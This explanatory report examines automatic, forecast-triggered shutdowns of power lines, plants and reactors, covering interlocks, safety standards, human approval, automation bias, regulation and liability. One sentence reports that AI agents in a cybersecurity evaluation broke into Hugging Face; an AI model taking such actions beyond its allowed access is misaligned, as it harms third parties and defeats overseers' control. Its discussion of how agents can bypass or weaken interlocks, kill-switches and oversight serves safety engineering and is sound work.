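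The interlocks also get their information separately from the controllers. In one test, the researchers made the controllers' pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. The controllers acted on the wrong value, while the interlocks used the true pressure. Real plants are harder to protect because the interlocks' own sensors can fail too.

The researchers tested the plant in 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, it stopped in 18. The table shows how many stops remained with agents, by model and by how the system checked each proposed action. In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted mainly when a new problem appeared.

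| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation of the result | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents prevented many stops, but some of their actions made things worse. When a drum was leaking, one unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's level, which drained it faster. The interlock stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when there was no agent. The agent had misjudged the fault, but the interlock still worked because it didn't depend on the agent's judgment.

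Asking the same model for a second opinion was a poor substitute for separate protection. It increased the number of stops in two of the five rows. The fixed rules did better overall, but in a separate test where an agent made deliberately inadmissible proposals, they blocked it in only 12 of the 20 cases.

These results are weak evidence about forecast trips, because the agents were trying to keep the plant running. The researchers did not test the plant without interlocks. They ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. They also paused the plant's clock while the agents decided. In the slowest setup, a decision took 405 seconds on average, and a failed reflux pump stopped the plant after about 414 seconds, so in a real plant that agent would have had almost no time to act.

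Separate logic doesn't protect the layers from a failure in equipment they share. A faulty valve can limit a vent to a fifth of its full flow even when an interlock commands it to open fully. Likewise, a forecast trip and a fault trip that rely on the same breaker will both fail if it sticks.

### What safety standards offer so far

IEC 61508, the main standard for electronic protection, is built around the safety function, a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). The standard was written for systems whose behaviour engineers specify in advance, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data.

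ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then sorts uses of AI into levels by how much safety depends on them. The last column below applies these levels to forecasts.

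| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A model opens the breaker, and the operator relies on it to keep the risk acceptable |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to decide automatically | A model looks for signs that a relay is wearing out |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system | A model helps engineers choose fixed trip settings |
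| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A forecast trip adds to fault protection that is sufficient by itself |
| D | Kept apart, with no effect on safety | A model on a separate network predicts electricity sales |

The same forecasting model can therefore be at level A1 or level C, depending on whether the operator needs the forecast trip to make the risk acceptable. If so, the model is a safety device and needs the evidence required of one. A failure of the model matters less if the risk is already acceptable without the trip. An operator who installs a forecast trip as an extra and later clears fewer trees because of it has moved the model from C to A1, perhaps without noticing.

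The technical report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards, and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, there are no known methods suitable for reducing the risk enough. According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III. At every level except D, the report allows only models that finish learning before they go into use, which would rule out a forecast trip that keeps retraining on live data.

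Nemko, a certification company, says the document gives guidance but sets no requirements, and describes it as a foundation for a forthcoming specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For now, an operator who wants to let a model trigger a shutdown has to build most of the safety case without a standard to follow.

### May a model add a trip but never block one?

A simple rule for dividing authority is to let the model start a shutdown but never prevent one, so that even a bad model can't weaken the fault protection. The equipment stops on a measured fault or a sufficiently bad forecast. If the fault protection misses 5% of harms and the forecast catches 60% of those, 2% of harms get past both. False trips add up, so one a year from the fault protection and four from the model make about five.

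This rule is a sound starting point, but designers can break it by accident. A model that can raise the trip limit, filter the sensor's readings or reset an interlock too early can in effect block a trip. Switching off fast-trip settings on a calm day also makes protection less sensitive, so the rule holds only if the ordinary settings are adequate on their own. A forecast trip can also disable other protection, for instance by cutting power to pumps that firefighters need.

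The rule fails more seriously when stopping is itself dangerous, because an extra trip can then cause the harm the model was meant to prevent. A forecast shouldn't stop a train in a tunnel or shut off a plant's cooling. The design therefore needs a way to delay the forecast trip in these cases, such as fixed rules based on measurements that let a train leave the tunnel before it stops. These rules should not delay trips triggered by measured faults.

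If any sufficiently bad forecast stops the service, an attacker could also cause a blackout by falsifying the forecast's inputs, without touching a breaker. Deep neural networks make this easier because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, small and seemingly random changes to their inputs can produce large errors.

The operator can require two unrelated sources, such as the weather model and wind gauges near the line, to agree before a forecast triggers a shutdown. This makes false inputs less effective, but it will also prevent some justified shutdowns. Limiting the area of each shutdown and having it expire automatically reduces what an attacker can gain from a successful attempt. A utility that expects such attacks may still be better off letting the model arm the fault protection and leaving full shutdowns to people.

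### Filters that use physics instead of past cases

A statistical forecast estimates how often harm followed similar conditions in the past. A predictive safety filter instead uses a physical model to calculate where the next command would take the system, and intervenes only if the system could no longer return to safety afterwards.

A train approaching a point it must not pass is a simple example. Let v be its speed, a its braking rate, t the delay before the brakes grip and d the distance left. The train can still stop in time as long as

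vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 300 km/h, with a three-second delay and the European braking rate used earlier, the delay term is 250 m and the braking term is 3,650 m. The filter does not override the driver until 3,900 m remain, and then it brakes. It doesn't need an accident probability or an action threshold, and if the formula is right, it never brakes earlier than necessary.

But the guarantee holds only if the formula is right. If wet rails reduce the braking rate by a fifth, the train needs about 4,810 m to stop and runs about 900 m past the point. A designer can assume the worst plausible rails, but then the filter will brake earlier than necessary on every dry day. For more complicated systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition describes barrier functions, a method from control theory that marks out a region the system can't leave as long as its backup control works. These regions are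 typically conservative, according to the edition.

Such a guarantee holds only if the model matches the equipment to within a known error and the sensors show the system's real state. Disturbances such as wind must stay within the assumed limits. The calculation must finish in time, and the brakes or valves must work when the filter activates them. The system must also be inside the safe region when the filter takes over.

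Vyas and Mercangöz tested something close to a filter. Before an agent's command took effect, the system simulated the next 30 minutes and rejected the command if the plant would cross a protective limit or lose too much of its safety margin. The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. Even so, adding this check to the fixed rules reduced the number of stops for only one of the four models, Qwen3 8B. The 30-minute simulation was also too short to catch problems that developed over hours.

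Filters suit systems whose physics engineers know well, such as trains, reactors and generators. Tokyo Electric Power's scheme for splitting the grid relies on similar knowledge. No equation predicts when a particular branch will break in the wind, so a utility that wants to act before the branch hits the line needs a statistical forecast.

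## Whether a person must approve the shutdown

A utility with a sound forecast and a well-designed shutdown still has to decide who gives the order. Requiring a person's approval, as many people would, makes the system safer only if that person has enough time and information the model lacks.

### Four ways to divide the decision

The machine can advise a person, who then chooses a response and carries it out. It can prepare a shutdown that starts only if a person approves it, or announce one that starts after a set time unless a person vetoes it. It can also start a shutdown on its own.

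| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Lead time needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The service keeps running | Hours to days, since people have to work out a response | People overlook the advice, or follow it without checking |
| A person approves | The service keeps running | Minutes, plus the time to carry out the shutdown | The approver answers too late, or approves everything |
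| A person may veto | The shutdown goes ahead | The veto period, plus the time to carry out the shutdown | The period is too short for a real check |
| The machine acts alone | The shutdown goes ahead | Only the equipment's own time, often seconds or less | An error takes effect at once, perhaps at many sites |

These lead times are rough, because someone who has rehearsed a decision needs much less time than someone who hasn't. PG&E's officer-in-charge uses models to decide on shutdowns days or hours ahead, while an earthquake warning leaves no time for anyone to approve a train's response. In the earlier solar storm example, a veto period could last at most ten minutes, because that was all the time left to decide.

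Approval and veto rules differ in what happens when nobody answers, though they may look the same on the screen. In the earlier power line example, a shutdown costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss that the fault protection would not, so the action threshold is 2%. Suppose the forecast is 5% and the person on duty has left the desk. The power stays on under an approval rule, at an average cost of $5 million, whereas under a veto rule the shutdown goes ahead and costs $2 million.

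If the model's probabilities are right and it proposes shutdowns only above the threshold, a shutdown should therefore go ahead when nobody responds. The best argument for requiring approval instead is that the operator doesn't yet trust the model. If the true probability behind a forecast of 5% is only 1%, leaving the power on costs $1 million on average, half as much as cutting it. That is a good reason to require approval at first for a new model, and to reconsider once the operator has enough results to check its calibration.

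### People who follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. These students knew that the gauges were always right and the computer was sometimes wrong.

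Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Professionals can make the same mistake as students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false message that an engine was on fire. Other instruments showed a healthy engine, yet every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

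The pilots may still have chosen sensibly, since ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing one engine. But if they would have shut down the engine on the message alone, their approval added no protection against a false message. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.

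### People who override correct warnings

Approvers can also reject correct warnings. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 warnings that software gave clinicians prescribing drugs. The clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, which suggests that clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all the warnings.

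The clinicians overrode 77% of warnings about allergies and 78% of warnings about patients with kidney problems. The reviewers found 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The clinicians therefore dismissed allergy warnings, which were usually unhelpful, about as often as kidney warnings, which were usually right.

Frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a task that alarms interrupted. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so they answered about a quarter if a quarter were true.

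Matching the odds would be disastrous with a low action threshold. At a forecast probability of 2%, 49 out of 50 shutdowns are unnecessary, but the operator should still order all of them. An approver who matched the odds would approve only one in 50, and would almost certainly miss the one that was needed. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test alarms that unreliable, but an approver who sees dozens of false warnings in a row will naturally doubt the next.

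The air traffic controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues did better, perhaps because they could see the aircraft for themselves. But the clinicians also had other evidence, in the patient's record, so people also need the time to check such evidence and the habit of doing so.

### What a second look is worth

An operator can estimate whether an approver helps by comparing the false shutdowns they stop with the justified ones they block. Suppose the model proposes a shutdown at a probability of 5%, with the same costs as before, and the approver rejects 60% of the unnecessary shutdowns. The saving per proposal is

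95% × 60% × $2 million = $1.14 million

Rejecting a justified shutdown costs $98 million, which is the $100 million loss minus the $2 million that the shutdown would have cost. If the approver rejects 5% of the justified shutdowns, the cost per proposal is

5% × 5% × $98 million = about $250,000

The approver is then worth about $900,000 per proposal. They would break even if they rejected about 23% of the justified shutdowns. If they rejected 30%, the cost would rise to $1.47 million and the operator would do better without them. Late approvals count as rejections, so a careful but slow approver can do as much harm as a careless one.

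Requiring human approval therefore has its own drawbacks, and an operator has to test the approver as well as the model. Airports already test their screeners by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images they examine. A utility could mix recorded storms and deliberately faulty forecasts into its exercises, then count how many of each the approver judges correctly. The exercises would need many cases where a shutdown is justified, because rejecting those is the more serious error.

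### When the request arrives among hundreds of alarms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant hours earlier, and staff had been struggling to stabilise it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is one every 2.4 seconds, whereas EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, treats about one every ten minutes as manageable in normal operation.

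A request to approve a shutdown may well arrive when staff are already busy, because the storm that raises the forecast risk also trips relays, damages lines and brings in phone calls. PG&E considered 24 distribution circuits for its July 2026 shutoff. If one person had been asked to approve each circuit separately, at two minutes per check, the last decision would have come after 48 minutes. The utility can reduce such delays by grouping related requests and giving them to someone who has no other duties during the storm.

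Approvers may also lose skills during long quiet periods. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they see and hear. Without such evidence, an approver can do little more than reject forecasts that are obviously wrong.

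### A reactor computer that calculates its own margin

For decades, nuclear plants have let computers shut down reactors based on a calculated safety margin. In many reactors, water flows past the fuel rods and cools them. If a rod gives off too much heat for the conditions, a film of steam covers its surface and keeps the water from cooling it well, so the rod can overheat. Engineers measure how close a rod is to forming this film with the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), the heat flow at which the film would form divided by the actual heat flow.

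No instrument measures this ratio directly. Combustion Engineering's *Functional Design Requirement for a Core Protection Calculator* (1985) describes a computer that calculates it from pump speeds, water temperatures, pressure, neutron readings and control rod positions. If the ratio falls too low, the computer signals the plant's protection system to trip the reactor. The company set the design limit so that there is at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the film does not form. The limit therefore allows for uncertainty, as an action threshold does, but the uncertainty is about the reactor's current state.

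The computer also projects the margin forward. One of its programs calculates how fast the coolant flow is changing and uses this to project the DNBR. The same projection appears in a diagram in *Core Protection Calculators*, training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A patent, *Method and apparatus for controlling a nuclear reactor*, claims a device that projects the ratio over a set period and selects the smaller of the current and projected values.

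In an invented example, the ratio is 1.60, the trip limit is 1.30 and the ratio is falling by 0.15 a second. A trip based on the current value would come after two seconds, and a trip based on the value projected one second ahead would come one second earlier.

This is a precedent for acting automatically on a prediction, but a limited one for forecast trips. The projection extends a change that instruments have already measured, such as pumps slowing down, so it is closer to a precursor trip. It also relies on known physics instead of patterns a model has learned from past failures. Other reactor trips make similar corrections. In a review of Westinghouse's designs, the NRC describes trip points that change with coolant temperature, pressure and power distribution, with compensation for signal delays.

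Operators don't have to approve the trip. *Digital core monitoring and protection systems*, a conference paper on Combustion Engineering's computers, explains that a monitoring system continuously shows operators how close they are to the limits, but the trip is automatic. They can change only certain constants in the protection computer, and only after activating a manual interlock. They can bypass its trips at very low power, but the bypass ends automatically when the power rises.

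The computer also signals a trip when it has an internal fault, such as a division by zero, a memory error or a calculation that takes too long. Its outputs stay in the tripped state until it has finished starting up. This is a sensible default for a reactor, where the protection system treats shutting down as the safe response, but it would be a poor one for a power line that supplies a hospital.

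People still approve the shutdown in one sense, because they approve the rule before the computer uses it. NRC staff had already reviewed and approved the design and its later modifications when Combustion Engineering compiled them in 1985. In German nuclear practice, automatic systems must be able to control a design-basis accident for the first 30 minutes, so that safety doesn't depend on operators' hurried decisions.

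### What official bodies ask for

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also want operators to set performance and safety limits at which the equipment returns to non-AI control. Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

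The agencies also prefer that data leave the control network without the AI system having permanent access to it. A model that only receives data over a one-way link can advise people but can't open a breaker. Following this advice strictly would rule out many automatic trips based on forecasts, unless the model ran inside the control network. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies ask operators to limit automatic control but don't forbid it.

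The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

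The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its requirement that two people separately confirm a result applies only to certain kinds of remote biometric identification. A system that shuts equipment down on a forecast without human approval could therefore comply in principle, if trained staff can monitor it, override it and switch it off.

These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

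The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes four levels of AI use, from a machine that assists human decisions to one that decides without human intervention. The NRC expects that higher levels may need greater regulatory scrutiny. This graded approach fits the calculation above better than a universal rule would, since an approver who adds little protection shouldn't excuse the operator from testing the model.

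Regulators first need to know where companies use AI. The research organisation RAND recommends that they require power companies to report any use of it in the electric system. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies on it. This is the start of an inquiry, although a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The utilities' answers are due in mid-November.

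The commission's definition of AI covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so utilities will have to list models that only advise. The inventory would be most useful if it also showed what happens when the person in charge doesn't respond.

Some advisers worry less about approval than about the ability to switch the AI off. In *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), the consultancy Gartner predicts such a shutdown by 2028. Its example is a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts power to whole regions. Gartner published no data or method with the announcement, so the date deserves little weight. The failure is plausible, though, since ordinary protection with unsuitable settings contributed to the Iberian blackout.

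Gartner recommends a secure "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. Staff could use it to disconnect a faulty model before it caused another shutdown, but often not in time to prevent the first. The Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the loss of power near Granada. The override should disconnect only the forecast trip, so that staff who are tired of false alarms cannot use it to turn off the fault protection as well.

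### One trip or many switches

The case for letting a machine act without human approval is much stronger for a model that can trigger only one trip than for a general agent that can operate many switches. Engineers can test the single-trip model on old data. An agent that controls 20 switches, each open or closed, can arrange them in more than a million ways, not counting the order of its actions.

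Simulations from RAND suggest why the range of possible actions matters. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models a grid where some companies generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. The companies take turns adjusting how much they supply or use, and all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. They usually choose a good option but occasionally a bad one at random.

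In one version, companies with AI could choose any possible level of supply or demand, while those without it could move only a little from their current level. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. When few companies had AI, the grid's overall performance improved and remained fairly stable. As more companies had it, more runs drifted towards a much worse state. A bad choice by a company with AI could be too large for the others to correct, whereas the small steps of companies without AI acted as a buffer.

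The researchers also tested AI that made companies decide more often, lose contact with the network less often or choose the best option more reliably. None of these changes produced the same decline. When the researchers limited the AI-enabled companies to small steps as well, the grid settled at a score of about −970,000, which was worse than the best results (near zero) but much better than the bad state (about −4.5 million).

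This is weak evidence about real grids. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model it adapted. "AI" in this version means only a wider choice of actions, and the AI-enabled companies follow the earlier model's rule. The simulation also includes no protective shutdowns and no person who approves decisions.

In its article for general readers, RAND attributes part of the decline to operators without AI who struggled to understand the other operators' unexpected moves. The working paper puts more emphasis on the size of the mistakes. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or keeping AI in less critical positions, but their results more directly support another of their proposals, limiting the actions AI can take.

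CISA and its partners make a similar distinction between kinds of AI. They say small, pre-trained models already run inside some industrial controllers, for example to help keep equipment in a known safe state. They say language models typically belong in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. They also advise operators to record an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff or other machines.

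Approving an agent's actions is harder than approving a single trip, because the approver has to understand a whole sequence of actions and how each one changes the effect of the next. The approval should cover only a specific list of actions, and software that the agent can't change should block everything else. Instructions alone are not enough. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

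People can approve a narrow forecast trip in advance by testing the model and fixing its threshold, much as the NRC approved the reactor computer. They can't do the same for an agent that works out its own steps, because nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Someone would have to approve its actions as they arise, which takes lead time. Such an agent is therefore least suitable for emergencies that need a machine's speed.

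## Who answers for a shutdown ordered by a machine

If a model cuts off a town's power and the storm then misses it, the people who sat in the dark will want to know who is to blame. Critics of automatic shutdowns fear that the answer is nobody. Their worry combines four claims, some much stronger than others:

- No identifiable person decided to shut the service down.
- Nobody can show that the shutdown prevented any harm.
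- The people who lost the service cannot contest the decision.
- The blame falls on an operator who had no real control.

### Whether anyone decided

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, contains the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it does. Matthias argued that they can't do this for machines that learn, because the programmer doesn't write the rules the machine ends up following and the operator can't predict them. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

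People make several decisions before a forecast can open a breaker. Someone chooses the action threshold, someone accepts the test results, and someone connects the model to the trip, and the company can name them all. They could not have predicted that the model would disconnect a particular line on a particular day, but they could know roughly how often it would be wrong. An engineer who approves a model with a tested rate of four false trips a year has accepted about four needless shutdowns a year and can fairly answer for them.

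This reply works for a model that has finished learning and controls a single trip. It is weaker if the model keeps retraining on live data, because nobody approved the version that acted, and it mostly fails for a general agent. Some errors will escape any reasonable test, as they do with bridges and valves, and investigators then ask whether the tests were good enough.

Too many parties may share responsibility for a shutdown. A supplier trained the model, a weather service provided the forecast, a committee set the threshold and a regulator raised no objection, so each can blame the others. The company can prevent this by making one officer answerable for the whole arrangement, as long as that officer has the authority to disconnect the model.

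### Whether the shutdown prevented anything

Defenders of automation can't show what would have happened if a forecast had not triggered a shutdown, but they argue that engineers can rerun a model if its version and inputs were logged. The model should give the same probability, and engineers can then change one input at a time. They might find that it would have left the power on if one wind gauge had read 5 mph lower. They could hardly learn this from an officer, who may remember the night differently a month later and can't set aside knowledge of the outcome.

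But a replay only explains why the model ordered the shutdown, so it does not refute the claim. The claim applies equally to shutdowns that people order, such as PG&E's in July 2026. It is therefore an objection to acting on forecasts at all, and has little bearing on whether a person or a machine should do so.

### Whether customers can argue with a threshold

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", in which an organisation makes a decision by rule and the people affected can't reach anyone able to change it. Passengers whose flight is cancelled can complain to the gate staff, but the staff are following a policy, and the managers who wrote it never hear the complaint. Davies is concerned with rule books and committees as much as with computers. He argues that such arrangements also harm the organisation, because it doesn't find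 out when its rule works badly.

A forecast trip could easily leave no one accountable if the company tells customers only that the model ordered the shutdown. Customers also have little say in human decisions, which shows that they are already in a weak position and is a poor defence of automation.

A published threshold gives customers something definite to challenge. They can argue that 2% is too low, or that the calculation ignores people whose wells need electric pumps. If they succeed, the change applies to every later shutdown, whereas persuading one officer may not affect what the next one decides. These challenges can work only if they reach somebody who can change the threshold.

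### Blame for the person on duty

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can likewise protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A control-room light had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

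Blaming junior staff is unacceptable, even though companies did it long before they had machine learning. Requiring a person to approve a shutdown can make the problem worse, because someone with two minutes to decide will get the blame for a needless blackout if they approve it and for a fire if they refuse, even if they couldn't check the forecast.

Of the four claims, this one identifies the most avoidable harm. PG&E's officer-in-charge has hours to decide and can question a meteorologist, so that officer has real control. When a machine acts alone, no employee has approved the shutdown, although the company may still look for someone to blame. The risk of unfair blame is greatest when a person has to approve the shutdown but can't check the forecast. A company should therefore not call anyone an approver until exercises have shown that they can reject a bad forecast in the time available.

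### PG&E's penalty for the 2019 shutoffs

Little law covers shutdowns ordered by machines, but regulators and courts have dealt with shutoffs based on forecasts and ordered by people. PG&E's penalty for its October and November 2019 shutoffs was mostly for how it carried them out. Its website failed, its online outage maps were inaccurate, and it gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 with medical needs. The lack of notice accounted for most of the penalty.

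The regulator set the penalty at $106 million in September 2021. According to CPUC (2021), PG&E's shareholders had already paid for $86 million in bill credits at the governor's direction, which reduced the net penalty to $20 million. CPUC's *Disposition of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Advice Letter* (2022) divides the $20 million into $12.2 million in credits for customers in the affected areas, $6.4 million for those with medical needs and $1.4 million for a programme that provides backup batteries. PG&E asked for a rehearing in October 2021, but the regulator approved its payment plan the following April.

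The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the regulator, wanted the credits to reflect how much harm each type of customer had suffered. CPUC staff rejected this because the penalty decision entitled every customer to an equal share of the $12.2 million. A restaurant whose food spoiled would therefore get the same amount from that fund as the owner of an empty holiday home.

A separate CPUC investigation examined the decision to cut the power and found that PG&E had failed to identify the risks of a shutoff and weigh them against the benefits. The regulator was reluctant to fine the company because utilities had needed to use shutoffs in 2019, so it imposed a remedy through electricity rates instead.

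PG&E would have owed most of the $106 million even with a perfect forecasting model, because its website and customer notifications would still have failed. A model that could trip a line within seconds would also leave no time to warn people first, which California's rules assume a utility can usually do.

### A customer's suit over a shutoff

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sought $2.5 billion for himself and others who had lost power in the 2019 shutoffs. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. He didn't claim that they were unnecessary or broke the regulator's rules.

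In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (2023), the California Supreme Court held unanimously that state law barred the suit because it would interfere with the CPUC's supervision of shutoffs. The regulator wants utilities to weigh the danger of fire against the harm of losing power. The court reasoned that if customers could claim billions for a shutoff, a utility would be more likely to consider its own liability as well.

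The court accepted that this might leave some customers without compensation, since the CPUC can't award damages. The court said customers should take that problem to the legislature. They can also file a complaint with the CPUC, ask it to order a utility to change its conduct, or take part when it writes new rules.

The ruling is narrower than a general immunity. The court left open whether customers could sue a utility that acted negligently and broke the CPUC's rules in deciding on a shutoff or carrying it out. It also didn't decide whether PG&E's terms of service protect the company. PG&E argued that the terms rule out liability whenever, in its "sole opinion", a shutoff is necessary for public safety.

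The ruling also describes a review that would suit automatic shutdowns badly. CPUC looks mainly at conditions when the utility cuts the power, and asks whether the utility reasonably believed there was "an imminent and significant risk". For a shutdown triggered by a forecast, people would have made the important choices months earlier, when they trained the model and set the threshold, so a review of the weather at the time of the shutdown would miss those choices. Since a model has no beliefs, the regulator would have to ask whether the people who approved it had good reason to treat a forecast above the threshold as a sign of such a risk.

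### PacifiCorp and the lines left on

The Oregon cases against PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, concern a failure to shut off power. Its managers left power lines on over the Labor Day weekend of 2020 despite forecasts of hurricane-force winds, according to KLCC's *PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit* (2026). Wildfires in the state killed 11 people that weekend and destroyed more than 3,000 buildings.

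In 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp liable for four of the fires. Associated Press' *Oregon appellate ruling in PacifiCorp case could jeopardize $1 billion* (2026) reports that the jurors found the company negligent for not cutting power despite warnings from top fire officials. According to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility's Wildfire Lawsuits Head to Oregon Supreme Court* (2026), later juries awarded 201 plaintiffs $1.25 billion. That averages about $6.2 million each. PacifiCorp denies negligence.

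The plaintiffs might not receive this money, because the Oregon Court of Appeals threw out the verdict and the awards on 8 April 2026. The trial judge had told jurors they could assume the evidence applied to everyone in the class action. The appeals court called this an error because some of the evidence, particularly about what had caused the damage, concerned only certain fires, some of them more than 100 miles apart.

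The Oregon Supreme Court heard the plaintiffs' appeal on 3 November. OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026) reported that many of the justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused the jurors, who had filled out a separate verdict form for each fire. But on 20 November the court widened its review to all the possible errors raised in the appeal, which could include the decision to allow a class action. Both sides must file further briefs in early 2027, and there will be no more damages trials while the appeal continues, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026).

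The reversal therefore didn't settle whether a utility is negligent if it ignores a forecast. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that PacifiCorp had no plan for cutting power before it was too late. If courts accept that argument, a utility could be liable for having no shutoff procedure, as well as for making the wrong decision on the day.

People can also dispute the effects of a missed trip. Associated Press' *Oregon jury orders PacifiCorp to pay $305M to wildfire victims* (2026) describes an Oregon Department of Forestry report on 19 fires in Santiam Canyon, where the largest of the four fires burned. The department found that embers from another fire started 12 of them. Downed power lines started the other seven, but the department says those seven did not contribute to the spread of the large fires. The plaintiffs' lawyers call the report flawed.

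### When one error costs the company more

Regulators' penalties alone don't always favour shutting down. For the 2019 Kincade fire, which destroyed 374 buildings, the CPUC required PG&E's shareholders to pay a $40 million penalty and bear $85 million in costs that the company could otherwise have passed on to customers. The $125 million total is not much more than the $106 million penalty for the 2019 shutoffs. But for the far worse fires of 2017 and 2018, a CPUC judge proposed penalties of $2.137 billion.

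Private claims make a bigger difference. PG&E set aside $13.5 billion for victims of its fires, while *Gantner* prevents most customers from suing over a shutoff that followed the rules. In Oregon, PacifiCorp had agreed by the end of June 2026 to pay about $2.3 billion in settlements with people outside the class action, and it will owe that money even if it wins in the state's highest court.

The cost-loss rule can show how this affects a company's decisions. Let s be the share of a shutdown's cost that the company pays, and t the share of a fire's cost. If the company considers only its own money, it will shut down when

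p > (s/t) × (C/L)

If the company pays the same share of the cost of a shutdown as of the cost of a fire, its threshold for cutting the power is right, even if that share is small. Suppose the right threshold is a 2% chance of fire, and the company pays 10% of the cost of a shutdown and 50% of the cost of a fire. Its own threshold is then 0.4%, so it will cut the power too often. If the shares are reversed, its threshold is 10%, and it will leave the power on when the forecast chance of fire is 5%.

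The electricity lost in the 2019 shutoffs was worth roughly $0.9 billion to $3.1 billion, by the earlier estimate. PG&E's penalty, before credits, was 3% to 12% of that. The company could have avoided most of the penalty by notifying its customers, so a well-run but unnecessary shutoff costs it little beyond lost sales, extra staff and patrols.

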